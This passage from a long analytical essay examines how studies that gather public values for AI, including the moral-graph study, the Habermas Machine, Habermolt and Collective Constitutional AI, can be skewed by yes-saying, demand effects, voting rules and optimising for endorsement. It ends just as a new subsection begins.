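For a paid online sample, then, 5 to 15 points is a reasonable range to expect. But Klingefjord and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a paid-participant platform that these surveys did not cover. The survey statements were also mostly about politics and conspiracies, and people may be more or less inclined to say yes to a story about a stranger's change of heart. On the Bovitz panel, the wording mattered most when respondents could answer "not sure", as moral-graph participants also could.

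One way to reduce yes-saying is to ask people to choose between two opposing versions of a claim, rather than whether they agree with one. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has done this by asking which version is more likely to be true and then how confident people are in their answer. Hill and Roberts think this works better than the usual formats, although they found no evidence that a multiple-choice format of their own was an improvement. Polis voters still choose between agree, disagree and pass. According to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, agree-or-disagree questions can inflate endorsement, and political scientists frequently overlook this.

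A moral-graph study could easily ask "Which of these is wiser here, or is neither?" and vary which card comes first, because participants already see both cards. If participants saw the four answers listed in the 2023 account of the study, they had less room for yes-saying than they would have had with the three in the later paper.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Demand effects are harder to measure because researchers don't know what participants have guessed. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deal with this by telling participants what result the researchers expect. About 19,000 online participants did one of several standard economics tasks, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. The researchers told some players that they expected people who saw these instructions to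 give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less.

On average across 11 tasks, the two groups' choices differed by 0.13 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that would be a gap of 6 or 7 percentage points between people who think the researcher wants a yes and those who think the researcher wants a no. The gap ranged from almost nothing, in a dull task without extra pay, to 0.29 standard deviations, in a game about returning money to someone who had trusted them.

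When the researchers instead told participants "You will do us a favor" by choosing more, or less, than usual, the average gap rose to 0.6 standard deviations, or about 30 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Using a model of people's effort in one task, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that participants valued pleasing the researcher as much as a 20% rise in their pay for results. So an open request changes people's choices substantially, but a hint about the hypothesis changes them only a little.

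Mummolo and Peterson found even less. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Telling some participants beforehand what the researchers expected to find did not change the results. Even when the researchers also paid people to respond as expected, the results changed only in some experiments, and not on average.

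Many of these participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers there need a high approval rating to get more work, so they have a reason to please researchers. This should have made them especially likely to show demand effects.

Mummolo and Peterson give several reasons why online surveys may resist demand effects. Each participant sees only one version of the material, so a helpful participant has to guess what other participants saw, work out the researcher's hypothesis from the comparison, and choose the answer that supports it. No researcher is in the room to give hints by smiling or nodding. Some participants may also not care what the researcher wants.

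The moral-graph study has less of this protection. The story's narrator explains what he used to believe and what he realised, so participants don't need to imagine other versions of the story. They have also just spent much of the session talking to a chatbot that thanked them for their answers, which is more like a laboratory conversation than an ordinary questionnaire.

A more important difference is that the moral graph has no comparison group. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the gap between two groups. If it had made everyone 10 points more agreeable, the gap would have stayed the same and they would rightly have reported no problem. The graph's result is the number of yes votes, so anything that makes everyone more agreeable changes it. De Quidt and colleagues measured the level of people's choices, so their figures are the better guide here.

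De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. This is probably true when researchers give different groups different instructions and keep their expectations to themselves, but the moral-graph study did neither.

### Attention works both ways

A post on a statistics blog, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), offers a less comforting explanation of Mummolo and Peterson's result. Perhaps the participants didn't act on the hypothesis because they hadn't read it. The post draws on work by a researcher named Sood, who found a lot of noise in Mechanical Turk answers even after restricting the job to workers who had completed at least 95% of their earlier jobs.

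If so, inattention increases yes-saying but reduces the bias from guessing what the researcher wants, because someone who skims the instructions can't make that guess but can still click yes.

Participants in the moral-graph study typed about their own lives in sessions that typically lasted 15 minutes. They were probably paying more attention than most people on a paid panel, because a careless respondent would have found the interview tedious. We should therefore expect less yes-saying from them than from the people on Lucid, but we should also expect them to be more sensitive to what the researchers seemed to hope for. Klingefjord and colleagues did not measure either tendency.

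### How a minority becomes a majority

A simple formula shows what yes-saying does to a vote:

observed yes = a + (1 − a)p

Here a is the share of people who say yes regardless, and p is the share of everyone else who say yes because they think it is true. Suppose 100 people read a story and 20 of them would say yes to anything, so a = 0.20. Of the other 80, 40% think the character became wiser, so p = 0.40 and 32 more people say yes. In total, 52 of the 100 say yes, which is a majority even though 60% of the attentive readers reject the view.

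Yes-saying adds a(1 − p) to true support, p, so it inflates unpopular views the most. With a = 0.20, support of 10% appears as 28%, while support of 90% appears as 92%. It therefore barely changes the result for a rule that nearly everyone accepts, such as "AI should be respectful". The danger is greatest where opinion is divided, which is where researchers most want to find agreement.

You can also solve the formula for p, but only if you know a. You can estimate a by asking half the participants the opposite question. People who say yes regardless will also say yes to the opposite, so the share of that half who say no is (1 − a)p. Subtracting this from the share of the other half who said yes to the original question gives a.

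For the question about the FBI director, a comes to 0.64 − 0.22, or 0.42, and p to 0.22 ÷ 0.58, or about 38%. Hill and Roberts use a different correction, which puts the true figure halfway between the two results, at 43%. They assume that the bias pushes both results equally far from the truth, an assumption they say they haven't tested. The two estimates are close to each other, and both are well below 64%.

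### Fifteen votes on an edge

The same formula shows how much of the moral graph yes-saying could explain, given at most 1,500 votes, or about 15 per edge. Suppose people who answer on the merits are evenly split on every story, so that p = 0.50 and there is no real agreement. An edge appears whenever at least 8 of the 15 voters say yes.

| Share who say yes regardless (a) | Expected yes votes | Chance that a story produces an edge |
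|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 58% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 79% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 95% |

Klingefjord and colleagues excluded only about 4% of pairs as contested. Yes-saying on paid panels runs between 0.05 and 0.15, and at those levels we would expect 28% to 42% of pairs to fail. Yes-saying alone would have to reach about 0.40 to produce the published result, and no one has found levels near that on most questions. So ordinary yes-saying does not explain the near-uniform agreement.

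The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them favour the sceptic:

- All 1,500 votes went to the 100 edges, and each edge received the same number. With only five votes on an edge, the chance of a majority would be 59% for a = 0.10 and 84% for a = 0.40.
- Nobody answered "not sure". If a tenth of the people who answer on the merits did so, and the rest still divided evenly, the figure for a = 0.10 would fall from 65% to 52%.
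- Every story attracts the same amount of yes-saying. A confusing story probably attracts more than a clear one.
- Voters answer independently of one another, which is reasonable because they didn't see each other's votes.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 rule, which excluded pairs that a substantial minority opposed, makes yes-saying an even weaker explanation. If opinion were evenly split, about 45% of voters would disagree at a = 0.10, and 30% at a = 0.40. Nearly every pair should then have failed the rule, but only two of the 71 did, although some dissenters may have chosen "unrelated" instead.

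Something besides yes-saying must have moved the votes. If 10% of people say yes regardless (a = 0.10), a 70% yes rate requires 67% of the rest to say yes on the merits. The stories would have to raise that share by 17 points, from 50%. De Quidt and colleagues' results suggest that a hint about what the researchers expect would shift answers by about 3 points in one direction, and an open request for a favour by about 15. These figures come from games about money, so the comparison is rough, but guessing at the hypothesis is unlikely to account for all 17 points. A persuasive story could, by changing what readers sincerely thought of the two values.

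Alternatively, two thirds of attentive readers may have agreed with the change before reading any story. GPT-4 chose pairs that looked like better and worse versions of the same value, so it would not be surprising if readers already preferred one side. The votes can't show whether readers already agreed or were persuaded, which is the reason to test the stories in reverse.

The low share of contested pairs is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If 70% of the public supported each change and nobody said yes out of habit, groups of 15 would produce a majority in favor 95% of the time. The published graph is therefore compatible with 30% of people rejecting every arrow in it.

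### Signs that agreement is welcome

Participants can pick up what a researcher hopes for without anyone stating it. Each of the three families of study has its own cues.

| Study family | Cues that a yes is welcome |
|---|---|
| Moral graph | The invitation to "help us"; a chatbot that thanks participants and asks them to confirm its summary; a narrator who explains what he has learned; a question that names the improvement ("become wiser") |
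| Habermas Machine | A statement presented as the group's own; a revision that responds to the members' criticisms; the same question about one's position before and after |
| Public constitution | The invitation to "help us pick rules"; statements that mostly describe a well-behaved chatbot; a button marked "agree" |

The story is the strongest cue in the moral-graph study and the hardest to remove. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the stories to convey their own sense of "wiser", so the text that explains the question also suggests the answer. A neutral story would have to include what the narrator misses about his old routines, and readers would then be asked whether he gained or lost more.

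Some participants saw themselves as helpers. In the comments that the Meaning Alignment Institute published, one wrote, "I'm happy to help improve ChatGPT", and another was honoured to take part. A person who feels honoured is more likely to give the researchers the benefit of the doubt, though these participants may also have been thoughtful and honest judges.

The published abortion interview shows how a chatbot can invite agreement. GPT-4 sent eleven messages, six of which opened by thanking the participant. In the second half of the conversation it asked seven yes-or-no questions, and a yes to any of them meant agreeing with something the chatbot had suggested or written. At one point it asked whether the things she paid attention to "open up new possibilities" for her. She repeated the phrase in her reply but added a condition of her own, that they would do so if she remembered to look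 to the Bible.

She also refused the card when it seemed to support other religions, so the chatbot's politeness did not make her agree to everything. But her convictions were unusually strong, and someone with only a vague idea of what matters when a boy won't do his homework would have less reason to refuse. The simplest fix is to ask open questions, such as "What does this card get wrong?", which a participant can't answer by agreeing.

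In the Habermas Machine study, the cues come from the group. Members who know that a statement draws on their opinions, and that the machine has revised it after their criticisms, may feel that rejecting it would be ungracious. Tessler and colleagues also asked people twice for their position on the issue. A participant who remembers her first answer may shift a little to show that the discussion was worthwhile, or repeat it to look consistent, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

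Researchers who ask the same question twice often cite a 2021 paper by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who concluded that the practice causes little distortion. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. By January 2025, 88 papers had cited the 2021 paper solely to justify such a design. The result may well hold for a five-person policy discussion, but those experiments don't establish that.

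The public constitution has the fewest social cues, because Polis voters read short statements by strangers, with no narrator or interviewer. But they vote with an agree button, so this method is the most exposed to yes-saying. Polis also makes yes-sayers easier to find, since each person votes on dozens of statements. Researchers can add a few pairs that contradict each other, such as "The AI should give advice" and "The AI should not give advice", and count the people who agree with both.

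## Writing a statement a group will endorse: the Habermas Machine

In the moral-graph study and the Polis votes, participants judged texts that did not depend on who else was taking part. The Habermas Machine writes a new text for each small group, based on what its members have just typed, and selects the version it predicts they will rank highest. Politeness and a tendency to agree can inflate their ratings too, but even a sincere endorsement is hard to interpret when a system has optimised the text to win it.

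### How a session runs

Tessler and colleagues call their system a caucus mediator, after human mediators who meet each party in private before proposing terms. Members of a group, usually five people, never talk to one another. In about an hour they work through three questions and follow the same steps for each:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
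2. The machine returns several draft statements. Members rate how far they agree with each one and how well it argues, then rank them.
3. The winning draft goes back to the group, and each member privately writes a critique of it.
4. The machine writes new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the winning draft. Members rate and rank these as well.
5. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one, and say whether their own view has changed.

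Members also rate their position on each issue, such as how strongly they agree that taxes are too high, before the first question and after the last. The researchers use these ratings to measure whether anyone's position changed. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

The machine chooses each draft through a simulated election among 16 candidates. The writing model produces the candidates, and the much smaller reward model scores them for each member. The researchers trained both models on data from 2,473 people who had discussed 1,630 questions. The writing model learned from statements that people had rated highly, and the reward model learned from their rankings.

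Choosing the statement that a group's five members are likely to accept matters more than writing the candidates. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election accounted for most of the endorsement, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2026 essay by several of the same researchers. The small reward model also predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model working only from a prompt.

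### A simulated election with five voters

Suppose that five people have written about the voting age, and the machine has three candidates. Statement A says to lower it to 16. Statement B says to keep it at 18. Statement C says to try 16 in local elections, improve civics lessons and then review the results. The reward model gives these scores, which are invented and run from 0 to 10 for simplicity:

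| Member | A: lower it | B: keep it | C: local trial | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 1 | 6 | A, C, B |
| Tom | 10 | 0 | 5 | A, C, B |
| Meg | 6 | 1 | 7 | C, A, B |
| Owen | 3 | 7 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Ruth | 3 | 8 | 6 | B, C, A |

The machine compares the candidates in pairs, using only the order of each person's scores. Meg, Owen and Ruth put C above A, and Priya, Tom and Meg put C above B, so C wins both pairs 3–2. C goes to the group, although four of the five ranked another candidate first.

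The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the candidate that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. If there isn't, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it compares the strength of the chains of wins. It also has independence of clones, meaning that near-identical versions of C would not split C's vote.

Adding up the scores would have made A the winner instead, with 32 points to 29 for C and 17 for B, because Priya and Tom like A so much that they outweigh the others. In an earlier system, the researchers tried rules based on the strength of people's preferences. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that such rules treat one person's strong feeling as comparable with another's and may reward people who exaggerate.

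Prediction errors can also change which drafts the group sees. If the reward model had scored A at 8 for Meg, A would have beaten both rivals 3–2, and the group might never have seen the local trial. Members vote on the drafts afterwards, but only on those the machine kept. The essay warns that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English, and suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

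### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. Mediators could raise their pay by about half through bonuses for the statements their group liked best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. A statistical model that allows for differences between participants estimates the chance of preferring the machine's statement at 57.5%, give or take four points.

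Only 439 people took part in the comparison with mediators. The abstract mentions 5,734 participants when reporting this preference, but that is the total for all the experiments.

The machine's lead is modest, given that it had learned from thousands of earlier rankings and the human mediators were fellow participants with a briefing. The researchers left out the critique round, so the result compares only first drafts and doesn't show how well a mediator would do after reading the group's objections.

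The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, although the researchers had tried to get the mediators to write more. Length raised people's ratings and rankings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for it.

A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less illogical than the mediators'. They also thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better and were less likely to give the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, so the machine's advantage seems to have come from better writing and a more impartial tone.

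### What the critiques add

In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people and 1,047 rounds of discussion, members preferred the revised statement to the original 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. But people may value a text more after working on it, whether or not it has improved.

The researchers tested this with another 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them for only some of the new statements. Members ranked the statements that took account of their critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. This is a well-designed control because members put in the same effort in both cases and only the content of the statements differed.

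It shows that the machine uses what people tell it, but not why people like the result. Ruth may rank the revised statement higher because it is a fairer proposal, or because she recognises her own remark about school-leavers in the second sentence. Both could be true. Tessler and colleagues take the preference as evidence of common ground, but someone can be pleased to find her point included in a proposal she still opposes.

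### How far positions moved

Members' ratings of their own positions are better evidence of convergence than their endorsements. The researchers used these ratings to calculate group agreement, the share of members on one side minus the share on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 points, a 4–1 split 60 and a unanimous group 100.

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of groups. A group's agreement rises by 40 points when one person moves from the smaller side to the larger, so an average rise of eight points equals a net switch of one person in every five groups, or about one participant in 25. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, or about one extra group in six.

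Some of this might have happened just because people read what others thought. To check, the researchers had 372 people, in 75 groups, rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement barely changed, falling by half a point on average, so reading other people's views was not enough. The difference from the groups that rated statements was statistically significant.

However, the control groups wrote no critiques as well as seeing no statements, and people can change their minds while working out an objection. The human-mediator experiment had no critique round, and in an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. So neither critiques nor an AI seem to be necessary for convergence. The comparison is imperfect, though, because groups that were already close to agreeing may have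 been more likely both to choose the mediator's statement and to converge.

Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what the rest of the group had initially thought. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allows people to shift. That may be right, but someone already moving toward the others' view will also tend to endorse a statement that expresses it.

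### The unmoved people who preferred the group's text

After each question, participants reported whether their view had changed. On 60.3% of occasions they said it had not, on 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's opinion, and on 4.6% that it had moved in some other way. But on 66.6% of occasions they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as best expressing their current view.

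On 39.7% of occasions, participants did not report "no change". Even if they chose the group's text every one of those times, that would not account for all the times it was chosen, so on at least 27% of occasions a participant said both that their view had not changed and that the group's statement expressed it better than their own words did.

The quality of the writing could explain many of these cases. Owen typed 65 words under time pressure, and the machine returned a polished paragraph that includes his point about maturity and several others he doesn't object to. He can sincerely prefer that paragraph without having changed his view, much as a participant could with a well-written values card.

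He may have shifted without noticing, as people sometimes do, and the position ratings did move on average. Still, the two-thirds figure is evidence of how acceptable the text was. The 30% who reported moving closer and the eight-point rise are better evidence of whether people changed their minds, and both are much smaller.

### Whose side the group moved to

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the Habermas Machine produced agreement by writing whatever the majority wanted. They converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers and placed each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, 29% of a divided group was in the minority. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to their share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Nearly all the statements (96%) fell between the most opposed opinions in the group.

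Members' own positions nevertheless tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, often enough to show that people weren't simply joining the larger side.

Meeting in the middle can produce some of this drift. Suppose four members rate their agreement at 6 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, and one member rates it at 2. A statement that gives the dissenter a weight of 0.36 would sit at 0.64 × 6 + 0.36 × 2, or 4.56. If everyone moved to that point, all five would be slightly in favour. Group agreement would jump from 60 to 100, because it depends only on which side people are on, even though the majority would have lost most of its enthusiasm.

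The researchers' other measure shows that this doesn't fully explain the result. When they rescored each person's rating as support for the group's original majority, support rose overall, whereas in the example the average would fall from 5.2 to 4.56. They call this parallel belief updating, meaning that people on both sides move in the same direction. They found no clear relationship between how far members moved towards the majority and how many of the statements they saw leaned that way.

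Agreement within groups is still weak evidence of agreement across the country. If the public were evenly split between a voting age of 16 and one of 18, and researchers sorted people at random into groups of five, about half the groups would start with a majority for each age. If every group then became unanimous behind its own majority, the public would be as divided as before. Convergence across the country requires different groups to move in the same direction on the same question.

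### Nine questions in the citizens' assembly

The virtual citizens' assembly made that test possible because every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected the 200 members. The members heard no experts and did no fact-finding.

On five of the nine questions, people across the assembly moved in the same direction:

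| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Positions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the shift in ratings was too uncertain to count as a change.

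Asylum is the most impressive case, because a minority position became a narrow majority in groups that never met one another. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the three marginal results could easily disappear in a repeat. Testing nine questions at the usual 5% threshold produces about one false alarm in every two studies on average. So the results for prisons and asylum are fairly solid, and the other three are suggestive.

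All five shifts were also towards agreeing with the statement as worded. Participants who enjoyed being listened to for an hour may be slightly more willing to click "agree" afterwards. Giving half the members the opposite wording, such as "We should not reduce the number of people in prison", would rule out this explanation.

The assembly also had no comparison group of its own. The earlier control suggests that reading one another's opinions would not have changed people's views, but it used a convenience sample and a different mix of questions.

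### Whether the model pushed them

Groups that never met might move in the same direction because people who think carefully about prisons tend to reach similar conclusions, or because the same language model wrote to all of them. To test for the model's influence, Tessler and colleagues calculated, for each group and question, how often the machine's statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then tested whether groups that saw more such statements moved further towards agreeing. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they conclude that the model's bias did not drive the shifts.

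That conclusion is stronger than the check supports. The estimated slope was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so values from just below zero to about 0.25 are compatible with the data. If the true slope were 0.25 and the researchers measured movement as a share of the group, a group that saw only agree-side statements would move about 12 points further than one that saw an even mix. That difference is as large as most of the shifts in the table.

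The position scores are also noisy. They explain 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions, and such noise tends to make a real relationship look weaker. More importantly, the scores measure which side a statement takes but not the reasons it gives. A statement could fall exactly midway between the two sides on prisons and still introduce every group to the same argument about reoffending.

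The pattern of results is better evidence for the researchers' view than the statistical check is. A model that pushed its own politics would be unlikely to raise support for both easier asylum and national pride, or to leave views on Brexit unchanged. A firmer answer would require having another mediator, either a different model or a trained person, work on the same nine questions.

Another experiment, *Beyond argumentation*, suggests how such shifts might come about. Some participants discussed abortion, handgun rules or voter ID with an AI that asked Socratic questions, while others used an AI that only corrected their grammar. After the Socratic dialogue, participants with extreme positions moderated them and donated more across party lines. Transcripts suggested that they had considered other perspectives more, although their arguments had not improved.

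This is encouraging, because considering other perspectives is part of reflecting better. But the moderation was concentrated among people who began with little confidence, had little contact with the other party, and were easily swayed by cues from political elites. It was largest on abortion, where the two parties had agreed most at the start. A procedure may bring people closer by exposing them to views they rarely hear, but it may also work best on those who are easiest to influence.

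### Accepting a text for a purpose

Critics of the Habermas Machine have mostly objected to the goal of agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design overstates how desirable agreement is, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whose moral views it includes.

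Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, so members may be endorsing a "settled disagreement". In that case, the members' common ground is shared information that they can use in later proposals.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom the researchers cite, analyses common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from what they believe. For example, two sisters who disagree about whether their father was a good man can accept the same wording for his obituary without either changing her mind about him.

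This is a good defence of the endorsement ratings, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that those ratings show convergence. The researchers have to rely on the position ratings to support the abstract's claim that discussants converged "on a shared perspective". People can also accept a statement for a purpose only if it has one. The sisters know that the obituary will appear in the newspaper, but participants in the experiments were accepting statements that would not be used for anything, so they had little reason to object to a phrase they would have fought over in a manifesto.

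Palomo Hernández underrates some advantages of private participation. Members who never meet can't dominate one another, and nobody has to contradict a neighbour in public, so fewer people should agree out of politeness. But Ruth can't ask Priya what she meant, and she sees Priya's view only as the machine has rewritten it.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes that drawback his main complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that deliberation requires trust, empathy and the friction of dealing with other people, so finding consensus among isolated people does not qualify. He points out that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect those they disagreed with. This would have been easy to add, and the moral-graph survey did ask about respect.

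Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg similarly argue in a letter to *Science* that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. Those choices can change the result. In the example with five voters, a different counting rule would have recommended votes at 16. Researchers could test whether people are less critical of a machine's statement by telling half the groups that a person wrote it.

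In the same issue as the study, *Science* published a commentary by Nyhan and Titiunik, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024). Whether or not that is true in general, it is a useful caution about this experiment. An assembly that moves to 51% support for easier asylum has not changed the asylum rules, and its members have not had to live with a change.

One practical response to several of these objections is to state the disagreement openly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every group statement include a line naming the conflicts that remain, and that members be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. The proposal is untested, but it would make endorsement more informative. If someone endorses "we all want young people to take an interest in politics, and we still disagree about votes at 16", we know that she shares the aim but has not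 agreed to a position on votes at 16.

### Scaling up from five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses larger groups and acknowledges that optimising for a large group's endorsement might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check a summary of 1,000 opinions for views nobody had expressed.

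The essay suggests working in layers. The organisers would divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then find common ground within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every level, which is an advantage over a single large summary.

Layers may weaken minority views, though. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 residents oppose a new road and sit two to a table. If each table's statement supports the road but includes a sentence about concerns, then all ten statements in every cluster support the road. In later rounds, only those sentences represent the opponents, who are a fifth of the residents. The machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight in groups of five, but that may not hold after three rounds of compression.

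Some later work uses AI to teach people to find agreement themselves. In Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues' *Agora* (2026), users draft a policy on, say, the minimum wage, and a language model predicts how much support it would get from 90 Americans whom an AI had interviewed. Users can click on an interviewee to hear extracts in the person's own voice, and revise the draft.

In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the interviewees reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support, and their proposals acknowledged more viewpoints. The students could win $50 for the most popular policy, so they were optimising for endorsement much as the Habermas Machine does. The predictions matched the interviewees' positions 82% of the time, but the researchers checked this on two policies that the interviews had covered, so accuracy could be lower for a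 student's revised draft.

### Delegates that deliberate for people

Other researchers replace each person in the discussion with an AI agent. *Habermolt* credits Jarrett and colleagues with a formal standard for such delegates, that a delegate should lead the group to the same outcome the person would have. The Habermas Machine's reward model is already a limited delegate, since it votes on a member's behalf in the simulated election, but the member sees the winners minutes later and can vote against them.

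Habermolt is a public website where that check is much weaker. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes in a memory file, and then joins deliberations on its own schedule. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. When somebody adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders, so some of the rankings that decide a result include placements that neither the user nor the agent chose.

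By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. Its developers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same four words. Agents from outside the site probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar. Longer notes on a user did not make an opinion more distinctive.

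Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may have had more unusual views. If the difference is real, it is an artefact of the design. The agents would agree easily because they share a writer, and a consensus among them would overstate the agreement among their users.

The developers also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, and found a trade-off between statements that agents recognise as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on. The site's own method did best on recognition, but two language models acting as judges rated its usefulness only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for a single prompt that asked for specific proposals. The judges disagreed sharply about how well the specific statements represented the agents, and no users rated them, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The trade-off is still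 plausible, because naming a deadline or a tax rate gives somebody a reason to object.

Users can correct anything their agent has said, and the site emails them each week about the action that looks most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but participants in the choice-blindness experiments accepted most altered answers even with the text in front of them. If no user has contested a group statement, that may be because few of them have read it.

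## Collecting rules for an AI model from the public

Researchers trained a chatbot on the rules that Americans voted on for Anthropic in 2023, whereas the Habermas Machine's group statements were not put to use. Other researchers have since criticised the method, called Collective Constitutional AI, and reused the list of principles it produced.

### Who took part and what they voted on

Huang and colleagues recruited their 1,002 participants through a survey company and matched them to US adults on age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race because the company didn't track it, and they did not match on political party. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and also discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people interested in the technology. Huang and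 colleagues expected it to have little effect because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it.

Participants cast about 38 votes each. (The paper's figure of 34 is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

The researchers first put 21 seed statements of their own on the platform, because pilot participants who saw no examples often proposed off-topic rules. They adapted seven from Anthropic's existing constitution and marked eight as potentially controversial, such as "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". They think the seeds made little difference, since 275 statements were eventually open for voting and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

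Nine of the 21 seeds are in the finished constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements from the public. All nine come from the 13 seeds that the researchers considered uncontroversial, and the public might well have proposed the same ones. None of the eight controversial seeds is in it, unless you count a principle against misinformation that also mentions conspiracy theories.

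Moderators cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks, and rules that seemed irrelevant or impossible to understand, and they reworded statements where they could. The researchers don't say how many were removed for each reason. The moderators cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That is a sound technical reason, but people disagree about whether a machine should inform on its users, so the cut also removed a statement that participants would probably have disputed.

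### How the bridging rule works

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups based on how similarly they vote. It uses a statistical method called principal components analysis to place each participant on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. In this vote it found two clusters, which the researchers report as 708 and 386 people. Those numbers add up to 92 more than the whole sample, and the paper contains no explanation for the difference.

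The clusters need not correspond to parties, religions or regions. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, and nobody compared Republicans' votes with Democrats'. They suggest that the high agreement shows public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides", though this may be true, it wasn't tested.

To choose statements, the researchers used a bridging rule called group-aware consensus. For a statement s and two groups A and B, the score is:

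score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group votes "agree", so passing lowers the score, as disagreeing does. A score of 1 means everybody in both groups agrees, and 0 means nobody in at least one group does. Multiplying the probabilities protects the smaller group, because a statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores only 0.18, however large the first group is.

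To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and worked down the ranking until they had 95 from the public. The last statement they took scored 0.723, roughly the score of a statement that 85% of each group supports. Matching the number of ideas made it easier to compare the models trained on the two lists, but it also made the level of support a public rule needed depend on the length of Anthropic's document.

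Two people split the statements into ideas and three merged the duplicates, settling disagreements by consensus. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two responses, which produced 75 principles. This changed the meaning of some rules. "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" became an instruction to pick whichever response is less likely to state things without being confident that they are true. The voters had approved a prohibition, but a model can satisfy the new version by picking the less overconfident of two overconfident answers. The researchers describe no further vote on the new wording.

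### A vague statement beats a specific one

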